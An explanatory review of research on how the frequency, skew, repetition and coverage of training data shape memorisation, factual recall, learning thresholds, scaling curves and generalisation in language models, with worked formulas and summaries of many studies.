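# How the Distribution of Training Data Shapes Reasoning and Generalisation in Language Models

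## What is a training distribution, and what counts as generalising?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a passage of text continues by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, called the corpus. The *training distribution* is the relative frequency with which items, tasks and patterns occur in that text. Some things occur millions of times, most occur rarely, and some occur in only one wording. Researchers study these proportions because they influence whether a model stores particular answers or learns a skill that also works on new problems.

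### How a model learns from text

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare training to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951. One player picks a passage, and the other guesses it word by word and hears the right word after each wrong guess. In training, the model does the guessing, and the passages come from the corpus. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns more than word order this way, because filling the blank in "The square root of 4 is __" requires arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing a fact about literature.

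Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Izzo (2026) shows in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a model with no limits on its form would minimise this loss by reproducing the corpus's next-token frequencies, so the objective rewards matching the training distribution. If "salt and" occurs 1,000 times and "pepper" follows 700 times, the best possible prediction gives "pepper" a probability of 0.7.

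A table of counts gives no prediction for a context that never occurred, and most passages of even twenty tokens occur at most once. Real models behave differently from the table in such contexts. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) with the counts from their training corpus. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly on about a fifth of a deliberately varied sample of contexts. Many of the worst mismatches were on passages that occurred only once or twice in the corpus, whose continuations the models did not reproduce.

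Developers train language models in stages. The first, *pretraining*, uses broad data and most of the computation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this stage for a family of open models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data are synthetic (generated by software), so developers now design part of the training distribution rather than collecting all of it. *Mid-training* keeps the same objective but uses a narrower selection of data. In *K2-Horizon*, this is about 1.9 trillion tokens weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work.

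*Post-training* turns the result into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. In preference training, it learns to favour answers that a judge preferred over ones the judge rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. Post-training usually involves far less text than the earlier stages. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in mid-training and 37.5 billion in post-training. Each stage has its own training distribution, but the term on its own usually refers to the pretraining distribution.

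### Skew, variety and repetition

The table defines the main properties of a training distribution. Its examples describe an imaginary corpus about countries and their capitals.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often an item occurs | "Paris" occurs two million times, "Funafuti" four hundred times |
| Zipfian skew | Frequency falls as a power of an item's rank | The tenth most common country name occurs a tenth as often as the first |
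| Long tail | Many items that are each rare but together make up a large share | A million small places with three mentions each together outnumber the mentions of Paris |
| Burstiness | An item tends to occur several times close together | "Funafuti" occurs thirty times in one travel article, then not for a million pages |
| Diversity | The number of distinct tasks, examples or wordings | "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital, Paris" are two wordings of one fact |
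| Repetition | Training more than once on the same example or document | The same encyclopedia page on France goes through training eight times |
| Coverage | The fraction of possible facts, skills or combinations that occur in a given kind of example | Every capital occurs in a plain statement, but only 20 of 195 occur in a two-step question such as "Which river runs through the capital of France?" |

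Frequency, diversity and repetition are easy to confuse. A fact that appears a hundred times in a corpus may come from a hundred writers or from one page copied across a hundred websites. The frequency is the same, but in the second case the fact has only one wording, repeated a hundred times. Developers commonly remove duplicate pages, which reduces both repetition and frequency but barely changes the number of wordings.

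Skew has a standard formula. In a *Zipfian* (or power-law) distribution over N items, the item of rank k takes the share

p(k) = k^(−s) / (1^(−s) + 2^(−s) + … + N^(−s)),

where s, the Zipf exponent, sets how steep the skew is. Take 10,000 items and s = 1. The sum in the denominator is about 9.79, so the first item takes 1/9.79, or about 10% of all occurrences, and the last takes a ten-thousandth of that, about 0.001%. The top hundred items take 53%. The 9,000 rarest still take 24% between them, which is why nobody can dismiss the tail as noise. In a corpus with a million mentions, the first item would get about 102,000 and the last about ten. With s = 0 every item would get a hundred. With s = 2 the first would take 61% of the total and the last would almost certainly not occur at all.

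Real corpora have this shape. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan et al., 2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo-2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model. The counts followed a Zipfian curve, with a few names such as the United States and France at the top and most of the others far below.

### Three senses of memorising

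Broadly, *memorisation* is performance that depends on the training data containing the particular answer or a close match. Researchers use the word for at least three different things.

The narrowest form of memorisation is verbatim copying. A common test gives a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 32. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to Pythia models. An exact match, however, does not prove that the model stored the passage. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, distinguish passages that a model recalls because the corpus contains many copies from passages that it can guess through general language ability, such as a list of consecutive numbers. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, report that a model with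 1.5 billion parameters completed 74.4% of one set of test sequences word for word, although none of those exact sequences had occurred in its training data.

Recalling a fact is different from reciting a document. A model may answer "Paris" without being able to recite any page that mentions it. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset built to study this difference, treats the two separately because models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that states it.

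In the loosest sense, memorisation means relying on the statistics of similar text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this distributional memorisation. They take related phrases from a question and its answer, count how often the two occur together in the corpus, and compute the rank correlation between those counts and the model's probabilities. A high correlation means that the model favours what is common in the corpus, whether or not it has copied anything. They define generalisation as a low correlation, but random guessing would also give a low correlation, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy.

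All three are forms of *in-weights learning*, in which the model stores information in its parameters during training. In *in-context learning*, the model uses information or examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

### Four senses of generalising

*Generalisation* is correct performance on cases whose answers were not in the training data. How much this shows about a model depends on how the cases differ from the training data. For decades, the usual test was to shuffle the available data, train on one part and test on the rest, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers. That test measures performance on new cases of a known kind, and models that do very well on it can still fail when the test cases differ more.

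Research on reasoning mostly uses three harder tests: new combinations of familiar parts, longer problems, and familiar problems in new surface contexts, such as another topic or phrasing. These tests are *out-of-distribution*, which means they differ from the training data in a specified way. Specifying the difference matters because researchers often conflate the tests. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separates two of them using the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Adding more numbers makes the problem longer. The problem is a new combination if it still has four numbers but requires a + (b × (c − d)), when training contained only expressions shaped like (a + b) × (c − d).

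Whether a model appears to generalise also depends on how it is scored and when it is tested. Accuracy scores one answer per problem. *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it also detects abilities that a model has but uses unreliably. Performance may *plateau*, barely improving for a stretch of training before rising sharply, and a researcher who stops training during the plateau may wrongly conclude that the data do not teach the skill.

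Suppose a model is asked, "A baker has 47 rolls and bakes 38 more. How many rolls are there?" It could reach the same answer, 85, in several ways. It may have been trained on this exact question, or have stored "47 + 38 = 85" from a table of sums. It may have combined rough regularities, such as that sums like this come to eighty-something and that 7 and 8 give a final 5. Or it may add column by column and carry the one.

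Changing the problem helps show which of these routes a model took. If it gets the answer wrong when the rolls become kilometres, it was relying on the wording. Longer numbers are a stronger test. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a web-scale corpus could easily contain every one of their sums. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, more than five million times the number of tokens on which the largest K2-Horizon model pretrained. A model that consistently answers random ten-digit sums correctly therefore cannot be recalling stored sums. Column addition needs only 200 stored cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). Each case is an *atomic fact*, a single fact or one-step operation learned on its own. *Composition* is combining atomic facts to reach an answer that none of them gives alone. So a model that has learned the rule has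 also memorised facts, but it can use them for any sum.

### Four ways to connect ability to data

The easiest method is counting. If the corpus is public, researchers can search it for text related to each test question and plot accuracy against the counts. The plot can show a correlation but not its cause. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the counts in the larger Pythia models, and they point out that these models may have stored more, or that more relevant text may have helped them to generalise. Common items also differ from rare ones in other ways. France, for example, is mentioned more often than Tuvalu, but it also has more pages on related subjects and perhaps easier quiz questions.

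*Influence functions* aim at individual documents. They estimate how an output would change if developers removed one document and retrained the model. Retraining once per document is out of the question, so the method uses a formula. Up to sign and scale, the influence of document z on output q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the output. Each gives the direction that training on that text moves the parameters. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters, and its inverse corrects for the parameters moving more easily in some directions than in others. The document counts as influential when the two gradients line up after this correction.

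The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and H is too large to invert exactly for a language model, so the approximations have to be tested. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They retrained the models without the text that carried a given grammatical pattern or fact, kept the test items that the models then failed, and checked whether influence scores ranked the removed text highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best figure was 35%. The scores are therefore a decent way to find candidate sentences, but researchers still have to remove the candidates and retrain to confirm their effect. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did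 this with models of 67 million parameters, and accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed matched random sentences.

Training small models on synthetic data gives the most control. Because a program writes every example, the researcher can set frequency, diversity or coverage exactly and knows whether a test answer occurred in training. For example, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained networks with as few as two layers on nested brackets and similar patterns, then measured how well they learned addition and sorting.

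The fourth method alters natural text before or during pretraining by inserting, deleting or repeating chosen passages. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes 3-billion-parameter models trained on text in which book excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times. Deleting passages also shrinks the corpus, so deletion experiments need a control. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) therefore also removes random sentences that do not mention the people or things under study, which separates the effect of losing the facts from the effect of losing text.

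Only these last two methods establish cause, because the researcher decides which model gets which data and holds the rest fixed, as in a drug trial. Any difference beyond the ordinary variation between training runs must then come from the data. Finding little or no difference is harder to interpret. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, accuracy on those facts fell by less than four points, possibly because their filters missed some wordings or because other text supplied enough clues.

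Cost is the main limit on these experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced it by running ten experiments in one training run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model has over a hundred times as many parameters and used about seventy times as many pretraining tokens. A small model may be unable to store rare items that a large one retains, and synthetic text lacks the redundancy and mess of real writing, which can make a rule easier or harder to find. An experiment at this size can prove that a property of the data can produce an effect, but it is much weaker evidence of how large that effect is in a frontier model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. Some developers already take this into account. The K2 Team, for example,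 chose its pretraining mix using benchmark scores predicted for full-size training rather than scores measured in small trials, and the chosen mix was largely web text.

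## How does frequency in the data affect accuracy?

Language models answer questions about common things more accurately than questions about rare ones. Researchers first measured this difference by counting mentions in public corpora. Later work has found a rough formula for the difference, thresholds below which a model learns almost nothing, and a possible link to the smooth curves that describe how models improve with more data.

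### Two findings from 2022

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training corpora of two open model families, and compared the counts with accuracy on two quiz datasets. The largest model, BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. The counts are rough, since only 33% of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

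Accuracy on rare facts improved with model size, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at 10^15. Even the lower figure is over five thousand times the size of the largest model in the study, so neither is a reliable forecast.

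Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in arithmetic. They asked three models, with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few worked examples. They also counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte corpus the models had trained on. They compared accuracy on questions whose first number was in the most common tenth with accuracy on those whose first number was in the rarest tenth, though even the rarest tenth occurred millions of times. With two worked examples, GPT-J, the largest model, got 36% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth than for the rarest. For addition, it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points.

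A model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well on common and rare numbers, so the gap suggests that GPT-J had not learned to multiply. But common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and the gap they found, like the distributional memorisation score, does not show how the model reached its answers. The gap also disappeared on one easy task. Given eight worked examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy, whether the numbers were common or rare, because the task only requires adding a zero.

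### Recall in newer models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a formula that combines model size with frequency. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas, and scored whether the references were real, correct and relevant. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

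quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the catalogue OpenAlex. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters would score about 0.18 on a topic with a hundred works and 0.57 on one with a million. The coefficient on model size is about three times the coefficient on the number of works, so it would take roughly 1,600 times as many works to raise the score as much as ten times as many parameters would.

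That ratio probably understates the effect of frequency. S counts works in a catalogue instead of mentions in the training data, and a larger literature contains more papers to remember as well as more mentions of each. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and adding frequency raises this to 60%. A second measurement, closer to the level of individual facts, used the citation counts of papers that the models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was recalling less-cited papers.

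Scale has not closed the gap between common and rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Better training methods do not seem to have helped either. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, and newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small recent models match much larger old ones.

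Unlike these studies, which test finished models, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) follows facts during training. The researchers first labelled which people, places and things each passage of English Wikipedia mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then trained models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text, about 3.6 billion tokens, and checked every 20,000 training steps which facts the largest model had gained and lost. It learned more of the frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared over a thousand times, while learning 8% of those that had appeared one to ten times. Part of the forgetting occurs because a model can only forget what it has learned, but a high count still does not guarantee that a fact stays learned.

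How often a subject appears in the pretraining data also affects what a model learns about it in later training. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued training three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 9,200 updated Wikipedia pages. The models learned new facts about people and places that were common in the pretraining data, but often lost them within a few passes over the pages. They never learned much about people and places that were rare in the pretraining data.

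### Thresholds

Averages like these can hide sudden jumps. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained a model with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, using biographies of 1.28 million people. When biographies made up 30% of the tokens or less, the model recalled almost none of the facts, but when they made up 40%, it recalled 80% of the facts.

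Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model trained until it had seen each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. The explanation that Gu and colleagues give is competition for space. A model of limited capacity lowers its loss most by storing whatever saves the most loss per unit of capacity. For a fact, that saving is proportional to its frequency. For web text, it shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), one more unit of capacity saves an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)). A fact is worth storing only when its frequency exceeds this, so

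threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

To test the formula, the researchers gave 10,000 biographies different frequencies and found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80% in models of different sizes. The formula predicted an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. By the same reasoning, discarding some facts can help a model learn the rest, because each remaining fact then makes up a larger share of the mix. When the researchers kept only 56% of the biographies at an unchanged mixing ratio, recall in the 410-million-parameter model rose from almost zero to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, it was almost zero.

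The threshold also appears when models learn procedures. Models trained on examples of calculating the slope between two points made a similar jump, even though the numbers changed from one example to the next. Real corpora mix facts of many kinds and difficulties, which have different thresholds, so the overall curve looks smoother.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found another kind of threshold inside models. A model represents "Miles Davis" as a vector s, which is a long list of numbers. To predict which instrument he plays, it transforms s through many layers into a vector o that produces "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, approximates the combined effect of those layers for nearly every musician. Merullo and colleagues fitted such formulas for 25 relations and tested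 them with edits to s that were meant to change the model's answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

The formulas worked reliably for a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays, once the two halves of its facts had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the OLMo models reached their counts after 41 billion tokens or 2 trillion.

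This seems to conflict with the finding that a model failed to learn biographies it saw 3,000 times. The most likely reason is the difference in capacity, since the biography model had 70 million parameters and also had to use them to learn web text, while OLMo-7B has a hundred times as many. The biography study also measured recall of individual facts, whereas the OLMo-7B study measured the structure of a whole relation.

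Linear structure affects what a model can do with a fact. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned models to match some cities with their continent's animal, as in "Paris → crab", without mentioning continents. They then tested whether the models also matched Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, with the crab. Across 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how easily a linear classifier could read the original answers (in this example, the continents) from the model before fine-tuning. Controlling for recall, subject frequency and the size of the relation lowered the correlation only to between 0.70 and 0.82. Frequency may therefore help a model generalise from facts as well as recall them, though a model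 can recall a fact without being able to generalise from it.

### From frequencies to learning curves

A language model's loss falls smoothly as its training data grow, roughly as a power of the amount of data. Researchers call this a *scaling law*. Thresholds are one possible explanation, because many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

Suppose that a model learns an item completely once it has seen it c times and knows nothing about it before then. Let the item of rank k have frequency k^(−s)/Z, where s is greater than 1 and Z makes the frequencies add up to one. After D examples, the model has seen item k about D·k^(−s)/Z times. This is at least c for every item up to rank

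K = (D / cZ)^(1/s).

The model makes an error when the next example concerns an item beyond rank K. The total frequency of those items is approximately

(1/Z) ∫ x^(−s) dx from K to infinity = K^(−(s−1)) / ((s−1)Z).

Putting the first formula into the second gives an error proportional to D^(−(s−1)/s).

With s = 2 the exponent is −1/2, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error tenfold. If the model needs ten sightings of each item, about 165,000 examples teach it the top 100 items and leave an error of 0.6%. About 16.5 million examples teach it the top 1,000 and leave 0.06%. Changing c moves the whole curve up or down but leaves the exponent alone. A heavier tail makes progress much slower:

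| Zipf exponent s | Error falls as | Effect of 100 times more data | Data needed to cut error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | D^(−0.67) | Error falls 22-fold | 32 times more |
| 2 | D^(−0.50) | Error falls 10-fold | 100 times more |
| 1.5 | D^(−0.33) | Error falls 4.6-fold | 1,000 times more |
| 1.1 | D^(−0.09) | Error falls 1.5-fold | 100 billion times more |

When all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, because there is no tail of rare items left to learn. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, works out this case, assuming that seeing an item once is enough to learn it. With 1,000 items, 37% remain unlearned after 1,000 examples and only 0.005% after 10,000. In this model, every item is separate, so learning one never helps with another. Novikov also shows that several mechanisms produce power-law curves, so finding such a curve does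 not prove that item frequencies caused it.

There is reason to doubt that word frequencies alone determine a language model's scaling exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) analysed artificial languages whose rules build sentences in layers, much as words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Some rules were far more common than others. When the task was to classify whole sequences, this skew set the exponent of the learning curve, as in the derivation above. When the task was to predict the next token, the exponent depended on the layered structure, and the skew changed only the details of the curve. Language models train on next-token prediction, so the word counts of a corpus are not enough to predict a model's scaling exponent.

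The other half of the explanation, that a smooth curve consists of many separate steps, has better support. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in over 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training and stayed flat again. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, with many early and a long tail of late ones. The researchers used the distribution of those times to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. They also used the times to give more weight to training examples whose tokens the model was about to learn, and loss then fell 11% faster. These measurements show when a model learns each token, but not why. The model may learn a token late because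 its pattern is rare or because it depends on other patterns the model must learn first.

### Must a model memorise what it sees only once?

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that on long-tailed data the most accurate learner has to memorise even cases it has seen only once. As Razeghi and colleagues describe his definition, a model has memorised a training example to the extent that its accuracy on that example is higher with the example in the training data than without it.

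In a hypothetical task, a model has to name the species in a photograph. Half of all photographs show a few common birds, which the model always names correctly. The other half show 1,000 rare species, each making up one photograph in 2,000, and no rule predicts their names. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, about 303 rare species appear exactly once and another 90 appear more than once. A model that remembers every species it has seen will name about 70% of new photographs correctly, while one that ignores the species it saw only once will name about 55% correctly. Although a single photograph may look like a fluke, the species seen only once together account for 15% of new photographs.

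The argument depends on how rare the cases in the tail are. Suppose that the rare half consists of a million species instead, each making up one photograph in two million. The training set then contains about 500 of them, nearly all seen once, and together they account for only 0.025% of future photographs, so remembering them adds almost nothing to accuracy. Memorising is also unnecessary when a rule gives the answer, as in addition, or when the model can look the answer up. The argument also assumes that storing one fact doesn't displace another. Under the competition for capacity that Gu and colleagues describe, a fact seen once may displace something more useful, in which case a small model does better to ignore it. Feldman's result therefore describes what the best possible learner would do with a given set of data, whereas actual language models usually need to see a fact many times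 to learn it.

### Is frequency itself the cause?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about common facts are simply easier than questions about rare ones. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern. The rare questions were therefore not harder to understand, though their answers may still have been harder to store.

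They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a standard web corpus, then trained it again after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few. But the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so it may have been weaker overall. A weaker model would also lose the most accuracy on questions it used to get right. The experiment supports a causal effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain because there was no control that deleted random documents.

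Two facts that appear equally often can give a model different amounts of usable evidence because they are worded differently. In *LMEnt*, among facts that occurred over a thousand times, those that the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both names written out, instead of with a pronoun or a description. Tokenisation may also make rare names harder to produce, because it usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. A model then has to produce several tokens correctly to give a rare name and perhaps only one to give a common name.

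The invented biographies separate frequency from these other differences. Gu and colleagues made 10,000 of them appear at different frequencies, but drew every person's details at random from the same lists and wrote them with the same sentence templates. On average, rare people's details had the same wording and number of tokens as common people's, and were otherwise no harder to learn. Accuracy still fell below the target once frequency was low enough, so frequency alone can decide whether a model learns a fact. It may not explain the whole difference in natural text, where a fact with ten thousand mentions also appears in far more wordings than a fact with ten.

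## Do skewed data help or hinder learning?

The learning curves in the previous section treat every item as separate, and they show that error falls fastest when all items are equally common. This suggests that a developer could help a model learn rare items by balancing the data, for example by removing some text about France and adding text about Tuvalu until every country had the same number of mentions. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026 where a model had to combine items, or learn one procedure that serves all of them, skewed data sometimes sped up learning, even of the rare items, and sometimes slowed it down.

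*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* uses the question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" as an example. The pretraining corpus of the OLMo-2 models mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, but Brazil has fifteen times the area. To answer properly, a model has to recall both countries' areas and compare them. This skew gives the model more evidence about France than about Brazil, and also makes "France" the more probable word.

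### Tasks that models learn faster from skewed data

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, trained small models from scratch on multi-step problems. In one task, the model had to give the value of an expression such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 without writing down intermediate results. The researchers drew the numbers from 1 to 50, either uniformly or from a Zipfian distribution with s = 1, in which the most common number occurs fifty times as often as the rarest. They tested both models on uniformly drawn expressions, which should favour uniform training, but the model trained on skewed data got 82% right, against 64% for the model trained on uniform data.

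The difference was larger in a task called state tracking. Each input is a series of four instructions for rearranging five objects, and the model has to give the final arrangement. There are 120 possible instructions. With uniform training data, a four-layer model learned nothing useful in 200,000 steps. With s = 1.5, the same model learned the task almost perfectly, although the rarest instruction made up only 0.03% of the instructions in the training data, compared with 0.8% in the uniform data.

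| Task | Model | Items with skewed frequencies | s | Result on uniform tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with four operations | 600 million parameters | Numbers from 1 to 50 | 1.0 | 82% accuracy, against 64% with uniform training |
| Four rearrangements of five objects | 4 layers | 120 rearrangements | 1.5 | Almost perfect, against no learning |
| Questions that chain three or four facts | 6 layers | 20 relations, such as "teacher of" | 1.0 | Faster learning |
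| School word problems with 2 to 8 operations | 124 million parameters | Numbers | 1.0 | Faster learning |

If the common numbers were also the easy ones, such as 1 and 2, skew could help just by giving the model easy problems first. Wang and colleagues therefore assigned the frequency ranks at random in these experiments. In state tracking, the model learned somewhat faster when the ranks followed the natural order of the permutations, but it also learned when they followed the reverse order.

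The amount of skew matters too. With the permutations in their natural order, the model failed at s = 0.5 and s = 0.75 and succeeded at 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. With random ranks, it also failed at s = 1.0. The model learned fastest at first with the steepest distribution, but by the end it did better with less skewed data, because the steepest distribution so seldom included the rarest permutations. When the researchers sorted the permutations into groups and gave every member of a group the same frequency, the model learned more slowly as the groups got larger. Varying the frequency across all the permutations is therefore more useful than making a few of them common.

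### Why common skills help with rare ones

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues analysed a much simpler task. Each of d skills has a hidden value of either +1 or −1. Each example lists k skills, drawn at random, and gives the product of their values. The learner has to work out the value of every skill. Ordinary algebra could do this with fairly few examples, but gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts its guesses in small steps and can get stuck.

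Let pᵢ be the frequency of skill i, wᵢ the learner's current guess and wᵢ* the true value. Early in training, the correction to the guess for skill j has a strength proportional to

pⱼ × |A|^(k−1), where A = p₁w₁w₁* + p₂w₂w₂* + … + p_d w_d w_d*.

A measures how well the guesses agree with the truth, with common skills counting for more. It is raised to the power k − 1 because each example contains k − 1 skills besides j, and a learner that has learned nothing about those skills can infer little about j from the product.

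The guesses start out random. With uniform data, A is an average of d random terms that mostly cancel out, so it is very small. With steeply skewed data, a few skills dominate the average and much less cancels. For 100 skills, eight per example, with s = 1.5 and initial guesses of typical size 1, A is typically about 0.1 with uniform data and 0.45 with skewed data. Raised to the seventh power, the skewed value is 40,000 times larger. The rarest skill occurs 24 times less often than it would in uniform data, but the correction to its guess is still about 1,650 times stronger than with uniform data. Once the learner has the common skills right, A grows and the corrections to the rare ones become even stronger.

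The paper formalises this in two theorems. With uniform data, a gradient-descent learner needs at least about d^(k/2) examples, unless it takes a similarly huge number of steps. With Zipfian data and s greater than 1, about d^(2s) examples are enough. In the case above, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 million examples for uniform data and one million for Zipfian data.

The theorems do not cover the experiments. They prove an advantage for skew only when k is greater than 4s. At s = 1.5 that means more than six steps, but the state-tracking problems had four. The second theorem also excludes the experiments with s = 1, and it assumes a learner that already computes a product and only has to find the hidden numbers, whereas a transformer has to learn how to combine the steps.

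Gradient measurements on the state-tracking model give more direct support. The researchers compared inputs that each contained one rare permutation and three others. Once the model had started to learn the common permutations, the gradients were much larger when the other three were common than when they were of medium frequency. So common skills made examples of rare ones more useful, at least in this model.

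### Facts: a shorter plateau and a slower finish

Skew can also help when a model has to memorise facts that can't be worked out from each other. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models, most with about 44 million parameters, on invented biographies. Each person had six unrelated details, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested recall with phrasings that the model had not seen used for that person.

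The model learned in three phases. It first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. It then plateaued, doing no better than predictions based only on these overall frequencies. Finally, it began to learn each person's birthplace and employer. The length of the plateau grew roughly as the number of people to the power 0.81, so ten times as many people made it about six and a half times as long.

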